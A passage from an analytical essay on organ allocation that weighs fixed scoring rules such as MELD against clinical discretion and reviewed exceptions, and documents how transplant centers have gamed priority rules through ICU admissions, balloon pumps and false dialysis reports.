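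Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and picked eight consequential systems, including ones that predict child maltreatment, job performance and medical risk. They tested each against seven objections, such as a mismatch between what the system predicts and what decision-makers care about, and the lack of a good way to contest decisions. They reported at least partial evidence for every objection against every system, though they counted studies of similar systems and their own reasoning as partial evidence. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers justify them, and that critics should not have to prove harm each time. Their minimum test of legitimacy is whether a system is as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers promise. A system could pass that test and still give the people it decides against no reason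 to accept the result.

None of the eight systems allocates organs. The paper mentions organ allocation as an example of an older method, in which people write the priority categories by hand. MELD falls between the two, since statisticians fitted its weights to data, but it uses only a few variables and anyone can read the formula. Wang and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred and say that their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system comes to their definition.

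Defenders of rules can answer that every method of choosing has a target, stated or not. A surgeon who picks the patient who will "do best" has also decided what counts as doing well, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Writing a formula forces someone to be specific. Narayanan and colleagues agree that this can be good, because it lets people debate a precise policy.

The alternatives that Wang and colleagues recommend are also mostly rules. They praise the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which prioritized people by categories such as age and healthcare work, because the public could understand and debate the order. They also suggest lotteries among qualified applicants, much like the drawing of straws that the Seattle committee discussed. They describe human judgment as noisy, biased and arbitrary. Their argument favors simple rules over complicated formulas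 and gives little support to bedside discretion.

### No rule foresees every patient

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of front-line discretion. Police officers, teachers and welfare workers deal with people whose circumstances are more varied than legislators foresaw, and Lipsky argued that the choices these workers make effectively become public policy. Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) draws on his eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. He argues that policies work properly only if such workers act as "sensible moral agents" who can interpret vague instructions and find compromises between conflicting values. He also thinks that how officials treat people matters as much as what people receive.

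Critics argue that a fixed rule covers only what its drafters thought of. If a patient's case has an important feature that they did not foresee, that feature does not affect the result. Critics conclude that nobody has really considered her case, so nobody can justify the result to her. Bovens and Zouridis give the example of Dutch speeding fines. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated system that replaced the procedure in 1990. They regard such rigidity as a form of arbitrariness, even though no official is favoring anyone. A surgeon who believes that blood tests understate how ill a patient is has much the same complaint about an allocation rule that relies on them.

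But people with discretion do not give everyone equal attention, as Zacka admits. On his first morning at the agency, which had just stopped seeing clients without appointments, a man who had come with two children shouted at him. Zacka was tempted to drop everything and help. Then he thought of the clients who had stayed calm. That afternoon a case manager told him to send her anyone he thought needed to be seen. He soon found that he could hide this new power by using the phrase "just doing my job". Lipsky thought that heavy caseloads force workers to process people in bulk, and that at worst workers fall back on favoritism and stereotypes.

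Discretion is also more likely to harm others in organ allocation than in traffic enforcement. Canceling an unfair speeding fine does not make another driver pay it, but moving one patient up the list moves others down, and they may have unusual features that nobody has examined. Critics of fixed rules therefore need to separate a patient's claim to a hearing from her claim to a higher place on the list. A clinician could listen to her, explain the result and report a possible fault in the formula without having any power to change the order. Zacka's point about how officials treat people supports giving her that hearing, but critics need a further argument to show that someone should be able to move her up.

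### Bad rules and rules in general

Some of these objections apply only to hidden or badly made rules. Colorado could have tested its software against the law and kept a record of each step. Developers can publish what their model predicts and ask the public whether that is the right thing to predict. Organ allocation already does better than many of the systems these critics describe because its criteria are public.

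Other objections apply to even the best possible rule. The people who write it will not know the patient, and it will not cover every case. Because the rule is fixed, the staff who apply it cannot change it. Defenders of rules can only reply that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

MELD's treatment of women is probably the critics' best evidence from transplantation. The formula was public, which allowed outsiders to find the fault, but women still waited 15 years for the correction.

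### What the position must show

Critics have to compare fixed rules with the discretion that patients actually faced. An attentive doctor who gives reasons and corrects mistakes is more accountable than a formula, but the Dutch grant officials and the Seattle committee were not like that. Besides finding errors in a formula, critics have to show that the rule took away patients' ability to question someone who could correct those errors.

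Those who favour more discretion must also explain why it is a better remedy than better rules. Bovens and Zouridis want parliament to review the software and citizens to be able to read its decision trees. Citron wants agencies to record how each decision came about and to publish their code. Both proposals would make fixed rules more accountable without letting anyone depart from them. The main exception is the hardship clause that Bovens and Zouridis recommend, which would let people point out circumstances the rules do not cover or plainly unjust results.

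In organ allocation, whoever applied such a clause would also have to answer to the patients who lost their place. Those patients would not be present and might never learn what had happened. A surgeon who moved a patient up the list and explained the decision only to that patient would be accountable only to someone with no reason to complain.

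## The case for a rule with reviewed exceptions

Under a rule with reviewed exceptions, a doctor who thinks the formula ranks a patient too low can request an exception, but must justify it to a reviewer who is not treating that patient and who makes the decision. The doctor's knowledge can still affect the result, and the reviewer looks after the interests of patients further down the list.

### The broken leg

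The position starts from Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. His friends know he won't go because he has a broken leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. The formula is sound, but broken legs are so rare that whoever built it probably had too few cases to include them.

The example is convincing partly because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and it is obvious why a broken leg would keep a man at home. The formula also has not already counted it. A surgeon's sense that a patient looks worse than her score suggests is a much weaker reason for an exception. If the surgeon is reacting to her yellow skin, the score already reflects it, because bilirubin causes the yellowing and MELD includes a blood test for bilirubin.

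Experts sometimes beat formulas when they have more information. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) found a few such cases, particularly in medicine. In one, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories made better predictions than a standard severity score. A later version of the score outperformed that kind of judgment.

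But extra information often does not help. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers could see each prisoner's record and talk to him. Their ratings had almost no relation to who failed on parole within a year, with a correlation of 0.06 at best, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the record had a correlation of 0.22, which is still modest. In another study, researchers gave volunteers a rule for guessing which baseball player had won an award and told them, correctly, that it worked 70 percent of the time. Volunteers who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

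The broken-leg argument therefore supports exceptions for checkable facts that clearly matter and that the formula leaves out, but not a general power to override the formula.

### Why rules misfire at the edges

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer explains why even a well-made rule will sometimes give the wrong result. A rule is a generalization that stands in for some purpose. For example, the purpose may be to let only responsible people drive, but the law sets a minimum age of sixteen. The rule therefore allows some reckless sixteen-year-olds to drive and bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well.

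MELD is used as a proxy for the risk of death without a transplant, but it is a poor one for some patients with liver cancer. *Fair is fair*, an article on American liver allocation, explains that the cancer raises the risk of death without worsening liver function, which MELD's blood tests measure. Lung scores have a similar problem with pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease of the blood vessels in the lungs that can cause heart failure. Schwarz, Vogelaar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of an Exceptional Lung Allocation Score on Organ Access*, note that these patients usually score low because their lungs still exchange gases fairly well.

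When a rule conflicts with its purpose, people can treat it as a rule of thumb and drop it, or follow it anyway and accept some bad results. Schauer thinks American judges mostly do something in between, presuming that the rule applies unless there is a very strong reason against it. For organs, this would mean that a doctor has to show that the score is badly wrong about a patient, not just that a different order would be a little fairer.

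A well-known difficulty with this approach is that if any case might be the exception, someone seems to have to examine every case in full, and then the rule saves no work. Schauer tentatively answers that an official can take a quick look and follow the rule unless something stands out. In organ allocation, doctors take that look when they decide whether to request an exception, and the board studies only the patients they put forward. This is practical, but it leaves out patients whose doctors never make a request.

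Schauer also separates whether a rule has given a wrong result from who may depart from it. Suppose the law forbids a police officer to bug a suspect without a court order, and the officer has good reason to think that bugging the suspect without one would be best this time. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer change the rule, because officers with that power would also use it when they were mistaken, and their mistakes could do more harm than the rule's. Rules also divide power between people, a point Schauer (1991) develops at length in *Playing by the Rules*. This is a good reason for letting the surgeon supply the facts and having a board make the decision.

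### The review board as a filter

A doctor who requests an exception is supposed to be on the patient's side, so the board has to distinguish patients the formula ranks too low from those whose doctors have simply argued well.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 waiting patients, the formula ranks 50 far too low. Centers request exceptions for 300 patients, including all 50. A lenient board approves 97 percent of the requests. A stricter board approves 90 percent of the requests for those 50 patients and 20 percent of the other 250.

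| | No exceptions | Lenient board | Stricter board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests granted | 0 | 291 | 95 |
| Justified | 0 | at most 50 | 45 |
| Unjustified | 0 | at least 241 | 50 |
| Genuine cases missed | 50 | 0 to 9 | 5 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | at least 241 | 55 |

At most one in six of the lenient board's exceptions is justified. Its leniency also hurts the 50 patients it is supposed to help, because they compete with at least 241 others who moved up with them. The stricter board helps 45 of the 50, and nearly half of the exceptions it grants are justified.

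Even the stricter board makes slightly more mistakes than a system with no exceptions. It would make fewer only if it approved less than 18 percent of the unfounded requests. Counting all mistakes equally may understate the board's value, since leaving a dying patient near the bottom of the list is probably worse than moving someone else up a few places. But that move could keep another patient from getting a liver, so the board can't treat unfounded approvals as harmless.

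The number of requests matters as much as the board's strictness. If centers had asked for only 60 exceptions, including the 50 genuine ones, the lenient board would have granted about 58, and at least 48 of them would have been justified. A high approval rate can therefore mean that a board approves almost anything, or that doctors ask only when they have a good case. Comparing how a board treats strong and weak requests is more useful. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* (Harris, Bearl and Wright, 2025) found that the American board for children's hearts approved 97 percent of requests that followed the official guidance and 85 percent of those that did not, a far smaller gap than the stricter board's. This comparison is rough because a request outside the guidance may still be genuine.

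A board that rejects many requests is not necessarily accurate either. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across eight European countries, lets centers request an exceptional lung score for patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension. Its criteria include low output from the heart and high pressure in its right side, and approval puts the patient in roughly the top 5 percent of the list. Schwarz and colleagues report that the board rejected almost half of the requests because they did not meet the criteria. Many of the rejected patients later got lungs through their ordinary score, and 36.8 percent of those died within 90 days, compared with 19.2 percent of patients with an approved exception. Some may have been sicker than the criteria could show, or may have become sicker while they waited. It is hard to say which, because the groups were small and the data did not include the board's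 reasons.

In the invented example, everyone knows which 50 requests are genuine, but a real board doesn't and may never find out. If it approves a patient and she gets a liver, nobody can observe whether she would have died without one.

### Who reviews, and when

The British panel for liver appeals, which considers patients who do not meet the national criteria for joining the transplant list, is a useful model of independent review. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*. Each of the seven British liver centers has one vote, but the center making the appeal may not vote, and an ordinary appeal needs four votes to succeed. The members have thresholds to apply, including a better than even chance that the patient will survive five years after the transplant with an acceptable quality of life.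 An ordinary approval puts the patient on the list without special priority. The panel also rules on "super-urgent" listings, which do bring priority.

Centers made only 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, and the panel approved most of them. Of the 95 adults who then had a transplant, 98 percent were alive after one year and 90 percent after five. The study had no matched comparison group, and these patients were fairly young, with a median age of 39. The results are good evidence that the panel did not waste livers on hopeless cases, but they can't show that these patients had a stronger claim than the people who would otherwise have received the livers.

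Exceptions also have to be reviewed before the transplant, because a board that rejects a request afterwards cannot give the organ to the next patient. In the American system for adult hearts, patients can receive a heart under an exception that nobody has yet reviewed. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* argues that this is a serious fault and recommends following the American liver board, which has reviewed nonstandard requests in advance since 2019. Advance review can be fairly fast, which matters because a very sick patient cannot wait long for a committee. The British panel gives its members 12 hours to answer a super-urgent appeal and aims to decide ordinary ones within five working days.

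### Writing recurring exceptions into the rule

If a board keeps approving the same kind of request, the formula probably has a gap that should be fixed. Hakeem and colleagues suggest that conditions such as acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease, may belong in the standard British criteria because appeals for them have repeatedly succeeded. Patients would then qualify without needing a doctor willing to appeal. The American lung score has already been revised to fix a gap. *Lung Transplantation for Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension* reports that evidence that the score underestimated the risk of death for patients with this condition led to a 2015 revision, which took more account of heart output, creatinine and bilirubin.

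Dawes and colleagues recommend much the same for formulas in general. If experts believe that some fact matters, statisticians can add it to the formula and test whether it improves the predictions. They can even add an expert's overall impression as a number. Dawes and colleagues urge people to "use their heads to improve their models", while others want experts to adjust individual predictions. On this view, a review board is useful mainly for collecting evidence about what the formula misses.

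A standard exception can be as badly designed as any other rule. American liver policy gave patients with the most common liver cancer extra points to make up for their low MELD scores. *Fair is fair* reports that these patients then did better than others on the list, and that median scores rose steadily, which suggests the correction was too large. Whoever sets the points for an exception should have to check the results, as they would for the main formula.

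### Objections from both sides

Defenders of fixed rules worry that exceptions will bring back favoritism. A center with more staff can write more persuasive requests, just as some Seattle candidates had doctors who wrote better case histories. The reviewers are often colleagues who will soon submit their own requests. Policies can also differ from place to place. *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation* describes a survey of five Canadian provinces, four of which gave extra points for repeated bile duct infections. Only Ontario had specific criteria for severe itching, which can also be a reason for a transplant.

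A subtler objection comes from an experiment Robyn Dawes ran on his colleagues. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had agreed to reject any graduate applicant whose grades and test scores fell below a certain level. Dawes secretly forwarded some of these applications to the committee anyway, choosing people with a special strength that their grades and scores did not reflect. The committee did not notice, and none of these applicants came close to getting a place. For each one, an applicant above the cutoff had a comparable strength. A board that hears only about one patient can easily overlook comparable cases. She may have a serious condition that the formula leaves out, but so may someone ranked above her whose doctor had no need to mention it.

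Supporters of exceptions can reply that without an official way to help their patients, doctors may find less open ones. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes a similar shift under American mandatory sentencing laws, which took power from judges and gave it to prosecutors, who could choose the charge without having to explain why. Where the penalty was death, many juries refused to convict. A written request to a board at least leaves a record that others can examine.

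Critics of fixed rules, by contrast, complain that reviewed exceptions are too narrow. A board with preset criteria is applying another rule, which has its own gaps. Schwarz and colleagues point out that patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension can qualify for Eurotransplant's exceptional score only when their hearts are already failing, although transplanting them earlier would be safer. And a patient gets a review only if her center asks for one.

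Cen and Raghavan would go further. They argue that when a decision can do serious harm, the decision-maker should assume that the person might be an exception, and impose the harm only once confident enough that she is not. They cite the US Supreme Court's 1976 ruling against mandatory death sentences, which required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime. Dying on a waiting list is just as irreversible, so on this argument every patient should get individual consideration, including those whose doctors never request an exception.

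This argument is hard to apply to organs. A court in doubt can choose the less harmful option and spare the defendant, but a review board cannot move one patient up the waiting list without putting others at risk. Doubt about the formula is a good reason to examine every patient more closely, but not to favor a patient because their doctor requested an exception.

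## How transplant centers game the rules

A doctor who thinks a patient ranks too low can ask a review board for help, but the center can sometimes raise the patient's rank itself by changing the facts that the formula uses. Gaming means changing treatment, data or listing behavior to gain priority rather than to help the patient medically. A center can give a patient a treatment that carries priority, or report a treatment that never took place. It can also choose whom to list, when to list them and which donors' organs they may receive. Only false reporting is plainly dishonest. A center that gives an unnecessary treatment or lists a patient years early can report both truthfully, so an inspector who checks its records will find them in order.

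A hospital can respond to incentives by making a patient look sicker on paper than she is. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market (by Jason Snyder)* (2009), a post on the blog Market Designer, a professor who worked on kidney exchanges recalls how hard it was at first to persuade surgeons that incentives mattered. Some answered that incentives might be important in economics but not in medicine, because no one chooses to become sick.

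### Intensive care before 2002

Before March 2002, the liver allocation rules gave first priority to local patients in intensive care, and transplant centers decided whom to admit there. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* uses the switch to MELD, a score that ignored intensive care, to test whether centers exploited this. If they had been admitting patients to intensive care to gain priority, they should have stopped after the switch.

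The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 percent in the year before the change to 13.4 percent in the year after. Patients were getting sicker over the same period, with the average MELD score at transplant rising from 18.3 to 20.0, so better health does not explain the drop.

Snyder also compared areas that had one transplant center with areas that had several. A center with no local rival already had first claim on the area's livers, so it had less to gain from putting more patients in intensive care.

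| | Year before MELD | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in intensive care, areas with one center | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients in intensive care, areas with several | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of those in intensive care, areas with one center | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of those in intensive care, areas with several | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Where centers competed, the share of recipients who were in intensive care was about twice as large as elsewhere, and those patients were less ill than intensive care patients at other centers. Both differences had mostly disappeared a year later. Snyder cautions that this does not prove competition caused the gaming, since areas with several centers may differ in other ways. But an earlier study of hearts, which Snyder describes, had similar results. Before a 1999 reform, patients in areas with more centers were more likely to hold the top status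 when they received a heart. After the reform made the top status less subjective, the link disappeared.

Snyder found no sign that healthier patients had been taking livers from sicker ones. If they had, ending the practice should have raised the average MELD score at transplant most in the areas with several centers, and it did not. Rival centers' efforts probably offset each other. If two hospitals each move their five sickest patients into intensive care, those ten patients end up in roughly the same order as before, but their care costs more. Neither hospital can safely stop on its own, because its patients would then drop below its rival's. The average can still hide individual losses, because a patient whose center used intensive care only for people who needed it may well have waited behind someone less ill.

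The rule that centers exploited here was fixed, so nobody had discretion to disregard a patient's placement in intensive care. MELD ended this form of gaming by ranking patients on a measure that centers found harder to change.

### Balloon pumps after 2018

In October 2018 the OPTN adopted a heart policy that again tied priority to treatment. It had good reasons to replace the old policy, which had only three tiers. By 2014 more than half of adult heart transplants went to patients in the top tier, whose risks varied widely. James and Smith (2024), in *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, cite waiting-list death rates within that tier of 4.8 percent for patients with an infected implanted pump and 35.7 percent for those on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs.

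The new policy has six statuses, and patients on ECMO get status 1. Patients can get status 2 with an intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates inside the body's main artery between heartbeats to help the heart move blood. Stable patients with a durable pump, which is surgically implanted and lets them live at home, fell to status 4. An OPTN committee had considered a score like MELD instead, but dropped the idea because the score would have taken too long to build and heart devices were changing too quickly.

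There are no standard criteria for when to start these treatments, but the policy limits when a device gives a patient priority. For example, to show that the heart isn't pumping enough blood to the body, a center must report a systolic blood pressure below 90, low heart output and high pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs.

The use of temporary devices rose sharply. The figures below come from studies that James and Smith review and from two others, *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2022) and *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* (Chouairi, Mullan and colleagues, 2021), which is about patients with less common heart diseases. The studies cover slightly different periods.

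| Support at the time of transplant | Before the change | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any temporary device | 13.5% | 44.5% | James and Smith |
| Balloon pump | 7.0% | 24.9% | James and Smith |
| ECMO | 1.2% | 6.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| Durable pump | 41.8% | 21.2% | James and Smith |
| Balloon pump, restrictive heart disease only | 9.9% | 31.0% | Chouairi and colleagues |

### When more devices mean gaming

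These figures could have changed even if no doctor changed a treatment. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, 10 of them have balloon pumps, and 50 hearts become available. If the pump brings no priority, about 5 of the 10 will get a heart, and they will make up 10 percent of recipients. If the pump puts them first, all 10 will get one, and their share will double to 20 percent. Something similar happened in reverse with durable pumps. Surgeons implanted 6.8 percent more of them in 2019 than in 2018, but the share of heart recipients who had one fell by half.

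Researchers can avoid the problem by counting devices when patients join the list. Chouairi and colleagues did this for restrictive disease, in which the heart is too stiff to fill properly, and found that the share of patients with a balloon pump at listing rose from 5.5 to 14.8 percent. James and Smith describe a national study which found that centers were listing more candidates of all kinds with balloon pumps and ECMO, and fewer on intravenous heart drugs. Differences in the patients' recorded characteristics did not explain the shift, so doctors had changed how they treated patients.

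Switching treatments in response to the new policy is not gaming if the new treatment suits the patient better, and arguably it often did. The median wait for a heart fell from 242 days to 78. A balloon pump is a temporary device, so it makes more sense for a short wait than for one of eight months. A durable pump had also become a worse route to a transplant. Of the patients who received one as a step toward a new heart, 34.8 percent had the transplant within 14 months under the old policy and 18.6 percent under the new one. A careful doctor might avoid the operation for that reason alone. That would be a response to the rule, but it would seem to help the patient too.

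The health of the patients who got the devices is more useful evidence. If centers were putting balloon pumps into people who didn't need them, the typical pump patient should have been healthier than before. James and Smith review one study in which these patients' recorded characteristics stayed about the same, and they take this as reassurance about gaming. In another study, pump patients who never got a heart died at much the same rate as before. But a study of 3,638 patients listed at status 2 found that those with balloon pumps had about the same risk of dying as status 3 patients on high doses of heart drugs. A center can therefore move a patient up a whole status by choosing the pump over the drugs, even when the patient's risk of dying is no higher.

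The rise in balloon pump use is most suspicious in restrictive heart disease, where the medical explanation is weak. Chouairi and colleagues write that patients with this disease, or with either of two other heart diseases they studied, do not benefit from devices like the balloon pump. Yet its use at transplant more than doubled in all three groups. Most of these patients joined the list at status 4 and had reached status 2 by the time they got a heart. The policy has criteria specific to their diseases that can also raise their status, but centers seem to have relied on the pump. The researchers suggest that pump use may have risen mainly because it gives patients a higher status.

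Some of those doctors may have been correcting a fault in the policy. Cardiologists had worried that ranking patients by device would place this group too low, since they were as likely to die waiting as others with a higher status. If the cardiologists were right, the pump may have given these patients about the right status. But it required an invasive procedure with a risk of bleeding and infection.

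The ECMO results are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that one-year survival after transplant among patients on ECMO rose from 69.4 to 84.0 percent. Faster transplants may have saved lives, since long periods on ECMO are dangerous and the median time on the list fell from 11 days to 5. Hospitals may also have become better at managing ECMO. But survival would also have risen if centers had begun to use ECMO on people who could have managed without it. The earlier and later patients looked about equally ill in the national database, but it lacks many of the details a doctor would consider, and the earlier group had only 50 people. Kim and colleagues leave both explanations open.

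An older example from heart allocation is more telling because it involved a new complication. Under the earlier policy, a catheter in the artery to the lungs counted toward priority. *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016), another Market Designer post, describes how centers then began seeking special priority for patients whose blood vessels were too damaged to take more catheters. Doctors had almost never seen this damage in patients on the waiting list before catheters brought priority, although the wires of implanted heart devices had also caused some of it. The post also links the pressure to use catheters this way to doctors' fear that their patients will die before a heart arrives. If that is right, the shortage partly causes the gaming, and doctors who distrust the list will look for ways around any rule.

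Nobody has yet been able to test the 2018 policy as Snyder tested the old liver rule. That would require the OPTN to withdraw the priority for balloon pumps. If doctors then used fewer pumps while patients stayed just as sick, it would be hard to argue that they had been inserting them for medical reasons.

### False reports in Chicago and Germany

In Chicago, the authorities alleged that patients were not receiving the care that gave them priority. According to an account Snyder quotes, based on reporting by the *Chicago Tribune*, some patients whom the University of Illinois program had listed as in intensive care spent weekends at home. One performed as a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when a suitable liver became available. The authorities also alleged that one listed patient was not eligible for a transplant.

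Raymond Pollak, a transplant surgeon at the university, brought the case under a federal law that lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. The university settled for $2 million in 2003, and two other Chicago hospitals settled related claims for much less. Because the cases were settled, no court ruled on whether the hospitals had cheated or what they owed the patients who had waited longer as a result.

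By then MELD had made intensive care irrelevant to a patient's priority, but it had another weakness. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a misleadingly low level. The original formula corrects for this by setting creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. For these patients, the creatinine value is based on the center's report of dialysis instead of a laboratory measurement.

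Take the patient from the earlier example, whose creatinine of 1.5 gave a score of 21. If the center falsely reports dialysis, the score becomes:

4.15 + 6.58 + 9.57 × ln(4.0) + 6.43 = 30.43

The false report raises the patient's score from 21 to 30 with no change in any blood test. Ten extra MELD points multiply the estimated death rate by about 2.7, so this patient's estimated death rate is about 2.6 times too high. MELD 3.0 reduces the reward for a false report but does not remove it. It sets creatinine to 3.0 for dialysis patients, so a man with these results, normal sodium and an albumin of 3.5 would rise from 21 to 29.

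False dialysis reports were central to the German liver scandal, which became public in the summer of 2012. An anonymous tip the year before had led investigators to the university hospital in Göttingen, where a surgeon had falsely reported that patients were receiving dialysis. Auditors then examined every liver program in the country and found serious violations at four, including Leipzig, where doctors had falsely reported dialysis for dozens of patients.

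Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter, arguing that moving some patients up the waiting list had put others in mortal danger. The regional court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. There was little doubt that the reports were false, but lying about a patient's data was not a crime in itself at the time, and the courts were not persuaded that the surgeon had intended anyone's death. Parliament closed part of this gap in 2013 by making deliberate misreporting punishable with up to two years in prison.

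The acquittal shows how difficult it is to hold anyone responsible for gaming. When a false score moves a patient up the waiting list, every patient she passes has a slightly lower chance of getting an organ. Some may die, but nobody can say which of them would otherwise have lived. A criminal court looks for a particular victim, but gaming spreads a small added risk over many people who never learn about it. The German law of 2013 avoids this problem by punishing the false report instead of its consequences.

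### Deciding who can receive an offer

Centers can also influence the outcome before patients are ranked. Snyder describes how, when waiting time still counted for livers, centers could list patients years before they needed a transplant, so that they would already have a long wait when the need arose. The records were still accurate. Patients whose doctors referred them late, perhaps because they had worse access to care, could not make up the time.

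Donor limits can keep a patient off a match run. Federal prosecutors in Houston allege that John Stevenson Bynon Jr., who directed abdominal transplantation at Memorial Hermann's Texas Medical Center hospital, made false statements about these limits in five patients' records, leaving them unable to receive a liver. Law & Crime reports that the limits once required the donor to be a 300-pound toddler. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas says in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records* that the patients, their families and other members of their medical teams did not know about the entries, and that Medicare kept paying for care as if offers were still possible.

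According to Newsday, the changes date from March 2023 to March 2024, and one patient was ineligible for about 149 days before dying. Hoodline's *Feds Say Houston Transplant Star Faked Charts, Kept Patients From Organ Offers* (2026) reports that the hospital found what it called "inappropriate changes" to the donor criteria and suspended the program in 2024. Three of the five patients died and two received transplants elsewhere, according to The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*.

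A grand jury indicted Bynon in January 2026 on five counts of making false statements, each carrying up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty, Puresource News reports. According to ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records says he did it* (2026), he acknowledged in a motion to dismiss that he had changed the criteria for all five patients, but said that they were too ill for surgery and that he had kept them on the active list until their health improved. He also argued that the changes were consistent with guidance issued during the COVID-19 pandemic. The charges were still pending in August 2026, when *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that he was due back in court that week. He also faces three civil cases.

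Even if a jury accepts that the patients were too sick for a transplant, that would not explain why Bynon did not mark them as temporarily inactive, which colleagues could have seen and questioned. A donor limit that no real donor could meet also stops all offers, but anyone who looks up the patient's status will think she is still in line for a liver.

### Inputs that centers control and inputs that others can check

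An obvious remedy is to use objective criteria, but "objective" can mean that a center can't change the input unless the patient's illness changes, or that an outsider can check that the report is true. The inputs in these cases differ in both respects.

| Input | Can a center change it when the illness has not changed? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Yes, by admitting the patient | Yes, from hospital records |
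| Balloon pump | Yes, by inserting one, if the patient meets the thresholds | Yes, from procedure records |
| Dialysis | Yes, by starting treatment early | Yes, from treatment and billing records |
| Time on the list | Yes, by listing early | Yes, from the registry |
| Severity of fluid in the abdomen, used for livers before 2002 | Yes, through a generous estimate | Hardly, since the estimate was subjective |
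| Donor limits | Yes, by typing in a new value | Partly, since impossible values are easy to spot |
| Blood tests | To a small extent | Yes, from the laboratory's own records |

Auditors can catch false reports, such as dialysis that never took place. They are much less useful when a doctor gives a patient an unnecessary treatment, like a balloon pump, because the records are accurate. An auditor would have to show that the doctor's judgment was wrong or insincere, and doctors can nearly always give a plausible reason for treating a very sick patient more aggressively. The OPTN can deal with this kind of gaming only by changing what it rewards, as it did when it removed intensive care from the liver rules.

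Audits also catch habitual cheating more easily than occasional cheating. Suppose auditors check the dialysis records of one in ten transplant patients, chosen at random. If a center has lied about one patient, they have a 10 percent chance of catching the lie. If it has lied about 20, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A few such audits would probably expose a program like Leipzig's, but they would most likely miss a surgeon who lies once for a patient he is desperate to save. The Chicago and Göttingen cases both came to light because people spoke up, which suggests that protecting informants matters at least as much as inspecting files.

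Some checks would take little effort. A computer could reject a donor weight that doesn't fit the donor's age, or warn a center when the donor limits set for a patient have ruled out every donor for a month. Sending the patient the same warning would make it much harder for a center to hide a change to those limits.

Blood tests do well on both counts, which is a large part of MELD's appeal, but centers can still influence the results. The blood thinner warfarin raises INR, for instance, and a center has some choice about which day to draw blood. A center gains less from these methods than from falsely reporting dialysis, and a doctor cannot easily triple a patient's bilirubin without doing real harm.

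### A risk score for hearts

For the same reason, researchers have proposed a score for heart patients that depends less on treatment. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* describes the US Candidate Risk Score, which runs from 1 to 50, with higher numbers for patients in greater danger. It combines weighted values for five laboratory measures: bilirubin, sodium, albumin, estimated kidney function, and a hormone that the heart releases under strain. It then adjusts for whether the patient has a durable pump, and for whether the patient is on ECMO or a surgically placed temporary pump. The score predicts deaths on the waiting list more accurately than the six statuses do.

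The inputs exclude the balloon pump, so a center could no longer raise a patient's priority by inserting one. That would remove the incentive behind the largest and most disputed change in treatment since 2018. ECMO still counts, though doctors are less likely to use it for priority alone because it is much more dangerous than a balloon pump. Even so, its use at transplant rose fivefold once it brought the highest status.

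Leaving treatment out of the score can also be unfair. A working balloon pump may improve blood flow to a patient's kidneys and liver, so her laboratory results get better and her score falls, even though she may still be unable to live without the pump. The six statuses avoid this mistake by treating dependence on a device as a sign of danger, but that also makes them easy to game. With a score based mostly on blood tests, a doctor might hesitate to give a treatment that would make a patient look healthier.

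The weights could also go out of date as doctors respond to them. Statisticians estimate the danger of being on ECMO from past patients' records, so the estimate depends on whom doctors chose to put on it and how long those patients waited. Kim and colleagues found that, after the 2018 change, ECMO patients were less than half as likely to die or deteriorate on the waiting list as before it. Weights based on the earlier patients would exaggerate the danger to the later ones and give them too much priority. Someone would have to keep re-estimating the weights, and the OPTN would have to adopt the new ones much faster than it corrected MELD for women.

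## What happened when doctors could request exceptions

Exceptions became more common in American heart allocation after the 2018 heart policy, although one aim of the policy was to reduce the need for them. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of recipients who held an exception at the time of transplant rose from 10 to 32 percent. Supporters of reviewed exceptions expect doctors to request them rarely and reviewers to turn down weak requests, but American heart allocation has not worked that way.

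The OPTN handles exceptions differently for livers and for children's hearts. This allows a comparison of three designs, but only a rough one, because the patients differ as much as the rules do.

### How an adult heart exception works

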